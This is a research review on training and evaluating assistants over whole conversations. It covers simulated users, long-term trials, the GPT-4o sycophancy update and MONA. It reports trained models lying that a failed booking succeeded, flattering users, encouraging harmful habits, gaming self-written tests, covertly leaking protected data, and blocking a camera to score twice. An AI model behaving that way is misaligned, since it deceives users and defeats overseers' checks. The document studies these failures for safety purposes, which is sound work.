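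Rewinding also undoes commitments. On the night she begs for an answer, the chemistry student could edit the message proposing the pact, and the tutor would have no record of it. A log would show her switching from the history with the pact to one without it, but that choice would reflect only what she wanted that night.

A developer could ask a user who has spent time in two branches which one she would keep and why. Her answer would compare two histories she has experienced. Developers could also use rewinds to choose where to branch in simulation. If many users return to the same kind of reply, that reply is a sensible place to try alternatives.

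### Whether simulated users react as people do

In the mental-health audit, 27 doctors gave 488 ratings of how realistic the simulated users' messages were. The average was 4.15 out of 5, and they called only 1% of the messages clearly artificial. This is the best 2026 evidence among these studies, but it only covers whether each message is plausible. Branching also requires the simulated user to react to two different replies as a real person would. Each reaction could look plausible even if the difference between them is wrong.

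For example, the question about what she would miss beat the table 73% of the time when the woman answered it and 12% when she ignored it. If the simulated woman always answers, the question is the better opening. But if real users answer half the time, it should win only 43% of the time, so the assistant would learn the wrong opening from the simulation.

Liang and colleagues came closer to testing reactions. In ten shopping scenarios, 30 people each dealt with two stores' chatbots, and their purchase decisions matched the simulated customer's 95% of the time. The simulated judge preferred the same store as most of the people in all ten scenarios. That result is still compatible with a true agreement rate of about 75%, and purchases are easy to predict when customers buy what the chatbot recommends.

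Wang and colleagues asked three annotators to distinguish conversations with people from conversations with their simulator. The annotators labelled 48% as human and 32% as simulated, and couldn't decide about the rest. Without a breakdown by the true source, those figures don't show how often the annotators were right.

Using one model in several roles adds another problem. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that judge models gave their own replies lower concern scores than other judges did. A model that plays the patient and also grades the counsellor, as GPT-3.5 did for Baruch and colleagues, may similarly react well to whatever it will later score well. Baruch and colleagues argue that using one model for both roles isn't the main danger, because any automated evaluator invites reward hacking. Using different models would at least stop the two roles from sharing the same blind spots.

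### Where to branch, how widely and how far

With three replies per round, a conversation of 25 rounds has 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, possible courses, even if the user has only one response to each message. Wang and colleagues cap the tree at 81 replies per round, which takes effect in the fifth round and means that at most 1,821 replies need a response. The search therefore has to drop branches before their endings are known. In the charity task, it keeps those in which the simulated person sounds most positive so far. It would probably drop a hard question that upsets the woman before it helps her, so this pruning brings back the local judgement that the search was meant to replace.

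Baruch and colleagues avoid exponential growth in the number of branches by continuing only from the best reply. With three candidates, five messages of look-ahead and 20 counsellor turns, generating the whole conversation takes about 380 messages. But the method doesn't simulate anything more than five messages beyond a rejected reply.

The branch point matters as much as the number of branches. The audit branches at the first reply that looks bad. In the student's pact, that would probably be on the night the tutor yields, two weeks after it made a promise it wouldn't keep. Branching there would test whether the tutor should keep the promise, but not whether it should have made it. DialFork's evenly spaced forks would be more likely to catch the promise, but nothing interesting would happen in many of the branches.

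Long simulations also accumulate errors. If a simulated user has a 95% chance at each message of staying on a course that a real user might take, the chance of staying on such a course is 77% over five messages and 36% over twenty. Some errors affect both branches equally and cancel out, such as making the user always a little too polite, but errors that depend on the assistant's reply don't, such as having the simulated woman always answer questions.

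Stopping early has its own cost. Liang and colleagues prove that if the rater sees *N* steps of consequences, the omitted part can change the difference between two conversations by at most

γ^(*N*+1) × *R* / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount rate and *R* is the range of possible reward at one step. With γ = 0.9 and *R* = 1, the limit is 3.1 after ten steps and 0.13 after forty. The proof assumes that the consequences shown are accurate, so it favours simulations as long as possible, while the simulator's errors favour short ones. Baruch and colleagues tried only zero and five messages, so their results don't show where a longer look-ahead would start to do harm.

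## Comparing relationships that last for weeks

Simulated users drift further from real ones as a conversation gets longer, so researchers who want to know how weeks with an assistant affect people have to study real people for that long. Each person can experience only one version of those weeks. A woman who discusses a job offer with a warm assistant every evening for a month can't repeat that month with a matter-of-fact one. By the time she tries the second assistant, she has already answered the employer, and a month of questions about her feelings may have left her wanting more or fewer of them.

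An outside reader comparing the logs of two month-long relationships might misjudge how the user felt about each. At ten minutes a day, each log would hold about five hours of chat, and outside readers misjudged users' feelings even about conversations of 20 messages. Logs also leave out whatever happened between conversations. Researchers therefore mostly run randomised trials, in which they randomly assign people to assistants, let them use the assistants for some weeks, and compare the groups' average answers. Participants never see the alternative, so they rate one relationship rather than choose between two, and separate ratings can hide differences that would be obvious side by side.

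### Warmth that wears off

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) is the largest trial of this kind. It varied how hard an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, tried to build a relationship with the user. The researchers did this with a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers added to the model's internal activity while it wrote. Adding the full pattern (a dose of +1) made the model joke, claim feelings and experiences, and show interest in the friendship. Subtracting it (−1) made the model cold and formal. Participants couldn't easily talk the model out of its dose, but they can when a developer only gives it written instructions.

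The researchers assigned each of 2,028 British adults, a sample that matched the census, to one of five doses from −1 to +1. Participants chatted for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about their own lives or about government policy. After each chat they rated the model from 0 to 100. The table shows how many points higher the ratings were in the groups with positive doses than in those with negative doses.

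| Measure | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | 7.4 |
| How likeable it was | 5.4 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 (could be chance) |
| Feeling that it understood them | 10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's chats ended | 6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 |

More warmth wasn't always better. People liked the model most at a dose of +0.5, and liked it less at +1.

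The advantage also shrank with use. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking models fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, the kind developers usually train on, systematically overestimate long-term approval of relationship-seeking behaviour.

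The data support that conclusion about the size of the preference, but people still found the warm models more engaging at the end of the month. If the gap had kept closing at the same rate, it would have vanished in the seventh week, though the appeal of novelty may well level off before then. The size still matters in training because developers have to trade warmth against other qualities, such as accuracy, and an inflated score for warmth would lead them to sacrifice too much of those qualities. Applying these ratings to training data is also an inference, since the participants rated live chats with one model, while raters in training usually choose between replies.

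Some measures moved the opposite way. Sadness at the end of the week's chats grew in every group, and faster with the warm models, even as people felt less understood. Psychologists call this a split between wanting something and liking it. In 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, and the researchers estimate that warm models put one more person in this category for every 23 who used them. But the category counts any rise or fall in a person's ratings, however slight. Most of the rise in sadness also came in the last week, when people were about to lose the model, so it is weak evidence of dependency. Still, four weeks with the warm models brought no measurable gain in emotional or social health that could explain the attachment.

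### The GPT-4o update

While Kirk and colleagues were running their experiments, OpenAI made a public mistake with short-term feedback. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not allowed for how people's use changes over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) reported that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so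 it isn't clear how much of the problem came from the click-based reward.

Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings, side-by-side choices and usage with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy, but it released the update because users had responded well. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

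A thumbs-up rates a single reply, but it has the same weakness as a choice between two replies because the user clicks before she has acted on the advice. OpenAI promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" in future. That would fix the problem if users grow dissatisfied with a flattering assistant over time, and researchers have since tested whether they do.

### Three weeks of agreement

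Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran five preregistered studies with 3,075 people. They instructed GPT-4o to affirm the user's views, stay neutral or, in the last two studies, challenge those views.

The first three studies covered single occasions. People said they wanted understanding and recognition from friends and family more than from AI. After one chat about a personal problem, they rated the affirming version higher than the neutral one on those kinds of support, but not on information. They also expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend or relative understand the same problem, and felt less need to talk about it again.

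The fourth study lasted three weeks. The researchers assigned 1,364 Americans to one of the three versions or to no AI. Those with an AI had twelve conversations with it about possibly unwise actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because automatic agreement can do harm in such cases.

People who talked to the affirming version felt more understood than those who talked to the other two, and this feeling grew over the three weeks. They also found the conversations more helpful throughout. By the end, they were almost as inclined to ask the AI for personal advice as to ask people close to them. They spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, but were less satisfied with that time (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small and the researchers had labelled the measure exploratory, so the result needs replication.

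If this finding holds up, long-term satisfaction is a weaker safeguard than OpenAI hoped. Three weeks of ratings would still have favoured the affirming assistant. The harm was to how people felt about their friends and families, which a developer would miss by asking users only about the assistant.

The sense of being understood fell over the month in Kirk and colleagues' study but rose over three weeks in Ibrahim and colleagues' study. Kirk and colleagues varied warmth, while Ibrahim and colleagues varied agreement, and the models, topics and questions also differed. People may tire of simulated friendship faster than of being told they are right, but neither trial compared the two.

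In the fifth study, 500 other people had three short chats with the affirming, neutral and challenging versions, in random order and without labels. When asked which one they most wanted to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the affirming version. These participants mostly said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the rest to say that it gave the most useful advice.

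This comes close to the comparison missing from shared-prefix data, since each person had three different histories and chose which to continue. But each chat had only three turns, so the choice reflects first impressions. Ibrahim and colleagues infer that letting users pick an assistant's style won't protect them from sycophancy. However, nearly half of the participants chose one of the other styles, and the people who had spent three weeks with one version never got to choose.

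### Preferences that follow the assignment

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather talk to an AI or another participant about a recent emotional experience. A random draw then assigned their partner, so many people had a five-minute chat with the one they hadn't chosen. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

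People enjoyed the AI more than a human partner mainly if they had chosen the AI. A language model rated the AI's messages as equally empathetic whether or not the person had wanted an AI, so the difference in enjoyment seems to come from the person rather than the messages. A trial that assigns assistants at random therefore measures something different from what people experience when they pick their own.

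Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whom they would turn to next time. Among those who had just talked to an AI, 70.1% chose the AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The gap also appeared among people who had originally wanted a human partner. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that past experience influences later choices.

The result looks a little different when initial choices are taken into account. Of the people who ended up talking to an AI, 68% had wanted one at the start, so the share who wanted an AI rose by only about 2 points. Of those who ended up talking to a person, 62% had initially wanted an AI, and that share fell by about 17 points. Most of the movement in these experiments was therefore towards people, after a short talk with a stranger. Every group had a conversation, so the experiments can't show what people would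 have said without one.

A fourth study, with OpenAI, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. The table shows the share who chose AI as a partner for talking about personal issues. They could choose a human partner as well.

| Assigned topic | Before | After 28 days |
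|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

Over the same month, the share who chose a human partner fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Twelve of the 13 conversational behaviours the researchers counted, such as the AI validating someone's feelings, were associated with a stronger later preference for AI and a weaker one for people. These correlations may arise partly because people who were warming to AI confided in it more.

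The study had no group that went without AI, so it compares topics and doesn't measure the effect of ChatGPT itself. It also kept only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. The personal and non-personal topic groups differed by 11 points at the start. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large if the groups were of similar size, and the exclusions may have left different kinds of people in each. The analysis adjusts for each person's initial preference, which probably reduces this problem. Even with these doubts, a developer who asks experienced users what they want should expect the assistant they have been using to have influenced some of their answers.

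### What a randomised trial can and can't show

Suppose a researcher randomly assigns a few hundred people to assistant A and a few hundred to assistant B, and after a month asks them to rate how good the relationship was from 1 to 7. Half of the A group answers 4 and half answers 6, while the B group splits evenly between 3 and 5. A's average is 5, one point higher than B's, and because the assignment was random, the assistants very likely caused the difference.

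The trial can't show which assistant each person would do better with, because each person gave only one score. The table gives two populations that would produce the same trial results.

| People who would | Score with A | Score with B in population 1 | Score with B in population 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| rate A lower (half) | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| rate A higher (half) | 6 | 5 | 3 |

In population 1, everyone scores one point higher with A. In population 2, half score one point higher with B and the other half score three points higher with A. In both populations, the A group has the same mix of 4s and 6s, and the B group has the same mix of 3s and 5s. More participants would make the percentages more precise but would not help tell the two populations apart.

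This doesn't matter to a developer who has to pick one default assistant and wants the highest average, because A has the higher average in both populations. It does matter if people can have different assistants, since giving each person the one that is better for them raises the average from 5 to 5.5 in population 2 but gains nothing in population 1. It also matters to anyone who thinks a change that leaves half of the users worse off needs a stronger justification than one that harms nobody.

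Comparing random pairs of participants doesn't help either. If the researcher draws one person from each group, the A user has the higher score 75% of the time in both populations, even though 100% of people prefer A in population 1 and only 50% do in population 2.

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, works out how far data can narrow this down. His main case is a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone is still using a product three months later. Suppose 60% of users stay when given the old version and 60% stay when given the new one. The change may have made no difference to whether anyone stayed, or it may have driven away up to 40% of users and kept an equal number who would otherwise have left. *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) likewise points out that a randomised trial can't count the people who benefit without strong, untestable assumptions.

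Knowing something about the users narrows the range. Suppose half are heavy users, of whom 90% stay with the old version and 60% with the new, and half are light users, of whom 30% stay with the old and 60% with the new. Overall, 60% still stay with each version. But at least 30% of heavy users, or 15% of all users, must have left because of the change, and the upper limit on the share of all users who did so falls from 40% to 35%. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) shows that a well-chosen split into two groups is enough to reach the tightest possible lower limit, or the tightest upper one. For relationships with an assistant, it might be useful to split people by how lonely they were at the start.

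All this assumes that a score means the same thing in both groups. Paul and Healy argue in *Transformative Treatments* that some treatments change people so radically that the treated group no longer matches the group it is compared with, and that the data can't reveal the mismatch. Suppose a month with A lowers people's expectations of company, so that they rate any conversation a point higher. A's one-point lead could then come entirely from the change in the raters. Asking both groups to rate the same recorded conversations before and after the month would help detect such a shift, but it wouldn't show whether the old standard or the new one was right.

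### One assistant after the other

A crossover design gets two scores from each person. Half of the participants use A for a month and then B, and the other half use B and then A. If everyone's scores depended only on the current assistant, this design would distinguish the two populations, because everyone in population 1 would score A one point higher, while only half of population 2 would score A higher.

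Crossover designs work in medicine when a drug leaves the body and the illness returns to where it was. Otherwise the first treatment affects the second period, which is called carry-over. Suppose everyone truly does better with A by one point, but people who have just had a month of A are tired of its warmth and rate B two points higher than they otherwise would. Those who start with A would rate A 4 and then B 5, or A 6 and then B 7, and seem to prefer B by one point. Those who start with B would rate B 3 and then A 4, or B 5 and then A 6, and prefer A by one point. Half of the participants would appear to be better off with B, which is the false conclusion the design was meant to rule out.

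A careful researcher would notice that the preference depends on the order. She could discard the second month's data, but that leaves an ordinary trial with one score per person. She could also add a break between the two assistants. A single conversation with Kirk and colleagues' models had no detectable effect on people's interest in AI companionship a month later, so a month's break may be enough after one chat. People who used the models for a month did show an effect, but Kirk and colleagues didn't report how long it lasted.

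Ibrahim and colleagues' fifth study was a small crossover with three chats in random order. They found no sign of an order effect, but they report testing only whether people tended to choose the first version they tried. A challenging assistant might seem harsher to someone who has just used a flattering one, and this test could miss that.

A break also can't bring back the original need. The woman will have taken the job or turned it down, and the chemistry student will have sat her exam. Crossover designs work better for needs that recur in much the same form, such as help with weekly homework. Even then, the second tutor would get a student whose study habits the first had helped to form.

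### Before, during or after

If the relationship changes the person, a developer has to decide whether to rely on the person's judgement from before or after the change. The chemistry student had a similar problem with her pact, but she predicted that she would change her mind, and the tutor hadn't caused the change.

The assistant hasn't influenced a judgement made beforehand, but that judgement is also the least informed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of falling in love for the first time, which teaches people something they couldn't have known in advance and can change what they care about most. People also may not realise that they are choosing a relationship. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI companions, describes a participant who created a character to help with a new job in healthcare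 and gradually began talking to it about other things, so any opinion she gave at the start was about a work tool.

Judgements made during the relationship are easy to collect, but people can want to use an assistant more or less than they like it, and how much they use it is hard to interpret. In the same interviews, another participant had stopped needing the AI to process things, which a developer who measured success by daily use would count as a failure.

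Someone looking back on a relationship knows the most about it, but the assistant may have partly shaped the standards she judges it by. The three long trials also took their final measurements as the conversations were ending, when people may be sad about losing something they wouldn't miss a month later. Asking again after some time away would reduce that effect, but the relationship would still have changed the person answering.

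Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, ask whether a rational decision should rest only on the preferences people have beforehand or also on those they expect to have later. With assistants, there is a reason to treat approval and regret differently. If experience tends to pull preferences towards whatever people have been using, as Shi and colleagues found, then approval of an assistant at the end of the month would be fairly weak evidence in its favour. Regret would be stronger evidence against it, because it goes against that pull. It still wouldn't be decisive, since regret can have other causes, such as boredom.

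Developers could also ask people beforehand which changes in themselves they would welcome. The woman with the job offer might be happy to become more willing to talk about her feelings, but not to care less about talking to her sister. If she turns to the assistant more often after a month, her earlier answer would help show whether she got what she wanted. Shi and colleagues asked people before and after the 28 days whom they would talk to about personal issues. A natural next question would have been whether those who had switched to AI were glad of it.

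## What an assistant learns to do when whole histories are the target

If a month with an assistant can change what a person wants, she may rate it highly at the end of the month because it served her well or because it made her easier to please. Training an assistant to earn that rating rewards both. This is the main argument for keeping comparisons local. When training scores each reply separately and ignores what happens later, it doesn't reward the assistant for changing the user in ways that would raise her later ratings.

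### Winning the verdict by changing the judge

Suppose the chemistry student asks a tutor about two problems. One tutor gives her a hint each time. Another uses its first reply to persuade her that exams hardly matter, then gives her the answer to the second problem. The table shows what each reply is worth to her before and after she is persuaded.

| Reply | By her original tastes | By her tastes after the persuasion |
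|---|---|---|
| First turn: a hint | 2 | 0 |
| First turn: the persuasion | −1 | 1 |
| Second turn: a hint | 2 | 0 |
| Second turn: the answer | 1 | 4 |

By the student's original tastes, two hints are worth 4 and persuasion followed by an answer is worth 0, so beforehand she would choose the hints 98% of the time. Once persuaded, she values her history at 5, while a student who got two hints keeps her original tastes and values hers at 4. If a developer compares those two ratings, persuasion wins 73% of the time. If the persuaded student reads both conversations and chooses between them, persuasion wins 99% of the time, because she now values the hints at 0.

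The result is different if a developer trains only on the first reply and the student judges it by her original tastes. The hint then wins 95% of the time. This protection fails if the persuasion changes her tastes while she is reading, because she then judges by her new tastes and picks the persuasive reply 73% of the time.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a general model of such cases. A person's cognitive state includes her preferences, beliefs and moods. It determines how she scores each step, and the system's actions can change it. In the paper's example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing them would make him believe them and want to see more. The first one scores −100 by his original tastes, and each later one scores +100 by his new ones.

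If the system maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step, converting him gives a higher total from the third step on. If it maximises his final judgement of the whole history, converting him gives a higher score even in a single step, because the converted Bob also judges the step that converted him. Carroll and colleagues call the final judgement "carte blanche" for influence.

They also prove that longer horizons can make influence worthwhile. In the student's case, persuasion earns −1 at the first turn and 4 at every later turn, while hints earn 2 at every turn. Over two turns, the scores she gives at each turn add up to 3 with persuasion and 4 with hints. Over three turns, they add up to 7 with persuasion and 6 with hints. The theorem covers a person who has two possible sets of tastes and can't go back after the change. If she then gives higher scores on average than any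 policy could earn without changing her, changing her is optimal over a long enough horizon.

The numbers alone don't show that the influence is bad. Suppose the first reply instead gets the student to try harder problems, which she dislikes at first and then comes to love. The table could be identical, but most people would call this good teaching. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their examples, and note that beneficial influence may be the whole purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot.

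Judging everything by the original tastes doesn't solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition would push him into it and keep him there. They compared eight possible objectives and found that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. The most cautious one allows only behaviour that the person would prefer to inaction under every set of tastes they could come to have, which in Bob's case leaves only inaction.

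### When the goal belongs to someone else

A conversation can also succeed as a whole but benefit the wrong person. Shani, Lang and colleagues, who developed MTPO, defend its use of feedback on whole conversations with the example of a seller who asks too high a price. The request may look bad on its own but make sense as part of a strategy to raise the sale price.

Suppose one version of a car dealer's assistant opens at $70,000 and closes at $58,000, while another opens at $50,000 and closes at $49,000 for the same car. Training on the final price favours the first version, but the buyer would prefer the second conversation because she pays $9,000 less. The Car Dealer environment rewarded higher final prices in this way. Similarly, Wang and colleagues counted a larger donation as a sign of higher user engagement.

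This objection is about whose goal the developer chooses, and local training doesn't remove it. A sales manager who rates single replies could also reward the high opening price if he knew the tactic. But when the whole conversation is the target, the assistant can discover tactics that neither he nor the buyer knows about.

### Incentives that appear by accident

A developer can also reward influence without intending to. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider a news recommender that a company judges by how well it predicts users' clicks. The recommender can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. It might narrow their interests, or drive away people whose clicks are hard to predict.

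They tested whether short-sighted learners pass up such opportunities. In one test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Defecting gains half a point now and loses a whole point at the next step. An agent that learns only from its current reward should always defect, and simple learners did. This is the desired result because an agent that sacrifices reward now to improve its later situation could do the same with users.

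The result changed when the researchers added an outer loop. They trained many agents in parallel and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of agents from the best 20%. Each agent still learned only from its current reward, but the population often learned to cooperate. Cooperation was more likely with larger populations and more frequent replacement. One learner without an outer loop also learned to cooperate in three of five runs, although its designers had set it to ignore the future.

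Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service in which showing people a topic raises their interest in it, and people return more often if they like the top story. Recommenders trained with the outer loop predicted clicks better and shifted users' interests faster and further. Above 60% accuracy, they changed users more than equally accurate recommenders trained without the outer loop. Moving each learner between copies of the environment, so that it couldn't benefit from its own influence, largely fixed the problem in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the news service.

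These are toy environments, and the news service made some drift inevitable. But developers of assistants also run something like an outer loop when they compare versions and keep the one users like best. If they choose by how many people come back, even an assistant trained strictly on single replies could come under some pressure to change its users.

### What training on simulated users produced

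Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on a simulated user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their scenarios. The conversations lasted only one or two turns.

In one scenario, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users of a therapy chatbot wanted encouragement for harmful habits, and the model learned to give it. When only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and treated everyone else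 properly.

Obvious remedies helped less than the researchers expected. Using safety examples for up to 75% of the training data barely reduced the harmful encouragement. When another model filtered out harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying but instead steered users away from booking, which is harder to notice.

*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) partly replicates this result in longer-form training. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model in dialogues with simulated users, using the user's emotional score at the end as the reward. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers varied the share of these users from 0% to 50%, then tested the model on 1,000 Reddit posts in which people ask whether they were at fault. Reddit readers had blamed half of the posters.

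The original model told 34% of the blamed posters that they weren't in the wrong. That figure rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10 points added to the share of validation-seekers, and didn't rise without them. Asking the model to say directly if they were wrong hardly helped, as the increase averaged 11 points for people who asked and 13 for those who made no request.

In Williams and colleagues' experiments, when users stated their goals during training, the model mostly targeted those who wanted validation. It endorsed them at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault. When the goals were hidden, the model couldn't distinguish these users from the rest, so it became more lenient with everyone.

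An outside judge didn't remove the effect. Zhang and colleagues replaced the user's emotional score with a rating of the whole dialogue by another model, which had access to neither the score nor the user's private goal. In tests with honesty requests, the gap between training where half the users sought validation and training where none did was 13 points, compared with 17 with the emotional score. The dialogue still showed how pleased the user was, so replacing the user with a neutral reader may not protect a developer from the user's tastes.

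The study varied the mix of users, not the length of the target, so it doesn't show that training on whole dialogues makes flattery worse than training on single replies. Williams and colleagues tried optimising over up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm. But training was unstable at that length, and they took this as a sign that their method was too weak. They expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon training improves.

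Such training is no longer unusual. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) lists several recent projects that train assistants over many turns with a simulated user, including one in which an outside judge gives each conversation a single reward. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulators may agree with the assistant's mistakes, so that the assistant learns to win the simulator's approval instead of doing the task.

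### Looking ahead without learning from outcomes

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to keep training local without making the assistant short-sighted. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval.

1. The developer divides a task into steps short enough for an overseer to judge, such as one reply.
2. The assistant takes a step.
3. The overseer scores its immediate merit and estimates how much it improves the prospects for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to.
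4. Training makes the step more or less likely according to those two scores alone. Rewards from later steps never flow back to it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the reply *y* after prefix *x* that maximises

*r*(*x*, *y*) + the expected sum of later rewards,

while MONA favours the one that maximises

*r*(*x*, *y*) + *a*(*x*, *y*),

where *r* is the immediate reward and *a* is the overseer's approval. In the student's case, a teacher acting as overseer would probably give the persuasion a low score, and the 4 points that the persuaded student later gives to each answer would never reach the reply that persuaded her. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this training removes the incentive to control later states and rewards. The assistant still has an incentive to influence the overseer's opinion of the current step.

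In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, which earned more reward the more tests it passed. The model also earned a reward for valid, correct tests, but nothing checked whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, which also counted the reward for the code towards the tests, the model learned to write very simple tests that poor code could pass. MONA differed only in not counting the code's reward towards the tests. Under MONA the model earned less reward, but its code did better on hidden tests.

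In a second task, the model had to write a summary without a protected personal detail and then make a decision from the summary. Ordinary training taught it to pass the detail on covertly, and MONA did not. But the covert signalling returned under MONA when approval was based on letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task and scoring the result, because the model learned to write summaries that influenced the frozen copy.

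That result counts against training on simulated branches, although Liang and colleagues found that simulated consequences made a shopping assistant much more honest. The two findings are compatible because showing the rater the outcome helps when the assistant could mislead them within one conversation, but does harm when the assistant can also influence how the simulation turns out. In the shopping task, the outcome came from a product list that the assistant couldn't alter.

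The third experiment used a small grid world in which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole but can score twice by blocking a camera. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the data the original team released. The agent cheated in 91.5% of runs after ordinary training and in none under MONA, where it did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

Those MONA runs used perfect approval. When Heath replaced it with approval that a model had learned from examples, he again saw no cheating, but the best run did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. He used at most 3,072 training steps, against about a million in the original, and attributes the failure to too little training. Real overseers will be imperfect, so the learned case matters more than the perfect one, but this experiment doesn't yet show whether learned approval can work well.

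### What MONA gives up

An assistant trained this way learns only strategies whose value the overseer can see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first thought was a blunder. An overseer would have rated the move poorly, and because this kind of training doesn't use the game's outcome, the program would never have learned that the move was brilliant.

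Ordinary conversations have the same problem on a smaller scale. If raters undervalue clarifying questions, an assistant trained with MONA will learn not to ask them, however much they help. The student's pact is harder, because the overseer has to predict weeks in advance whether the tutor will hold out. MONA is in effect a shared-prefix comparison in which the rater deliberately looks ahead, so it works only as well as the rater can predict what will happen.

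Developers can compromise by letting each reward also train actions taken a few steps earlier. In the grid world, a longer horizon improved performance, especially when the approval was noisy, but it also made cheating more likely. In early 2025, when models were much weaker than today's, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for existing systems, whose cheating they thought developers could still detect and correct. They proposed it for systems whose strategies people can't evaluate.

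### Flattery in a single reply

The strongest objection to local comparisons is that they also reward influence. Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in conversations with only one reply. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't fix flattery, because a flattering reply needs no planning. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses flattery in the standard setting of one prompt and one reply.

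Short horizons can reward influence that longer ones would discourage. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets more clicks today but makes people trust the recommendations less. A recommender that maximises the next click keeps showing it, while one that plans further ahead stops. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for optimising language models for users' well-being, similarly objects that signals about an assistant's next reply favour agreement and validation, and that companies rarely measure what happens to people later.

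This shows that local training isn't safe by default, but it doesn't refute the argument about plans that take several turns. Raters can learn to spot a flattering reply because they see it directly, and clearer instructions may help. If an assistant changes a user's tastes over a month through replies that each look harmless, no rater of single replies will see anything wrong. A verdict at the end of the month rewards that plan, whereas local training does so only through the choice between versions.

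Intermediate signals may help with both problems. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts several user behaviours at different times after a reply, instead of one overall reaction. A developer can then see which behaviour the assistant is exploiting and penalise it, but only if someone chose to measure that behaviour.

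### Comparing histories without training on them

A developer can also have people compare whole histories without training on their answers. For example, she could train two tutors on single replies, have students use each for a month, and find out which month went better. No reply is then rewarded for improving the final judgment, which answers the objection that training pushes the assistant to manipulate the judge.

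Training a tutor on single replies doesn't make students' ratings of the month trustworthy, because the tutor may still flatter students, and flattered students may rate the month highly. The developer can reduce this risk by asking students beforehand what they want and by measuring things that flattery can't improve, such as exam results. She would need many students, because average effects may be small. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that small effects on each person can add up when hundreds of millions of people use a system.

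The separation between evaluation and training also weakens each time she uses the results to choose a version. Comparing two tutors once a year applies little selection pressure. Testing twenty every week and copying the best ones would resemble the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, and the evaluation would become a training target. She could limit this by using some of the results only to detect harm, not to rank versions.

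She can still use what she learns to improve training by explaining it to the raters. If the evaluation shows that students do better with tutors that ask them what they have tried, she can tell the raters, who then reward such questions when they judge single replies. The assistant then learns from the outcome only what a person has understood and endorsed. This is slower than training directly on the evaluation results, and it loses any benefit that nobody can explain.
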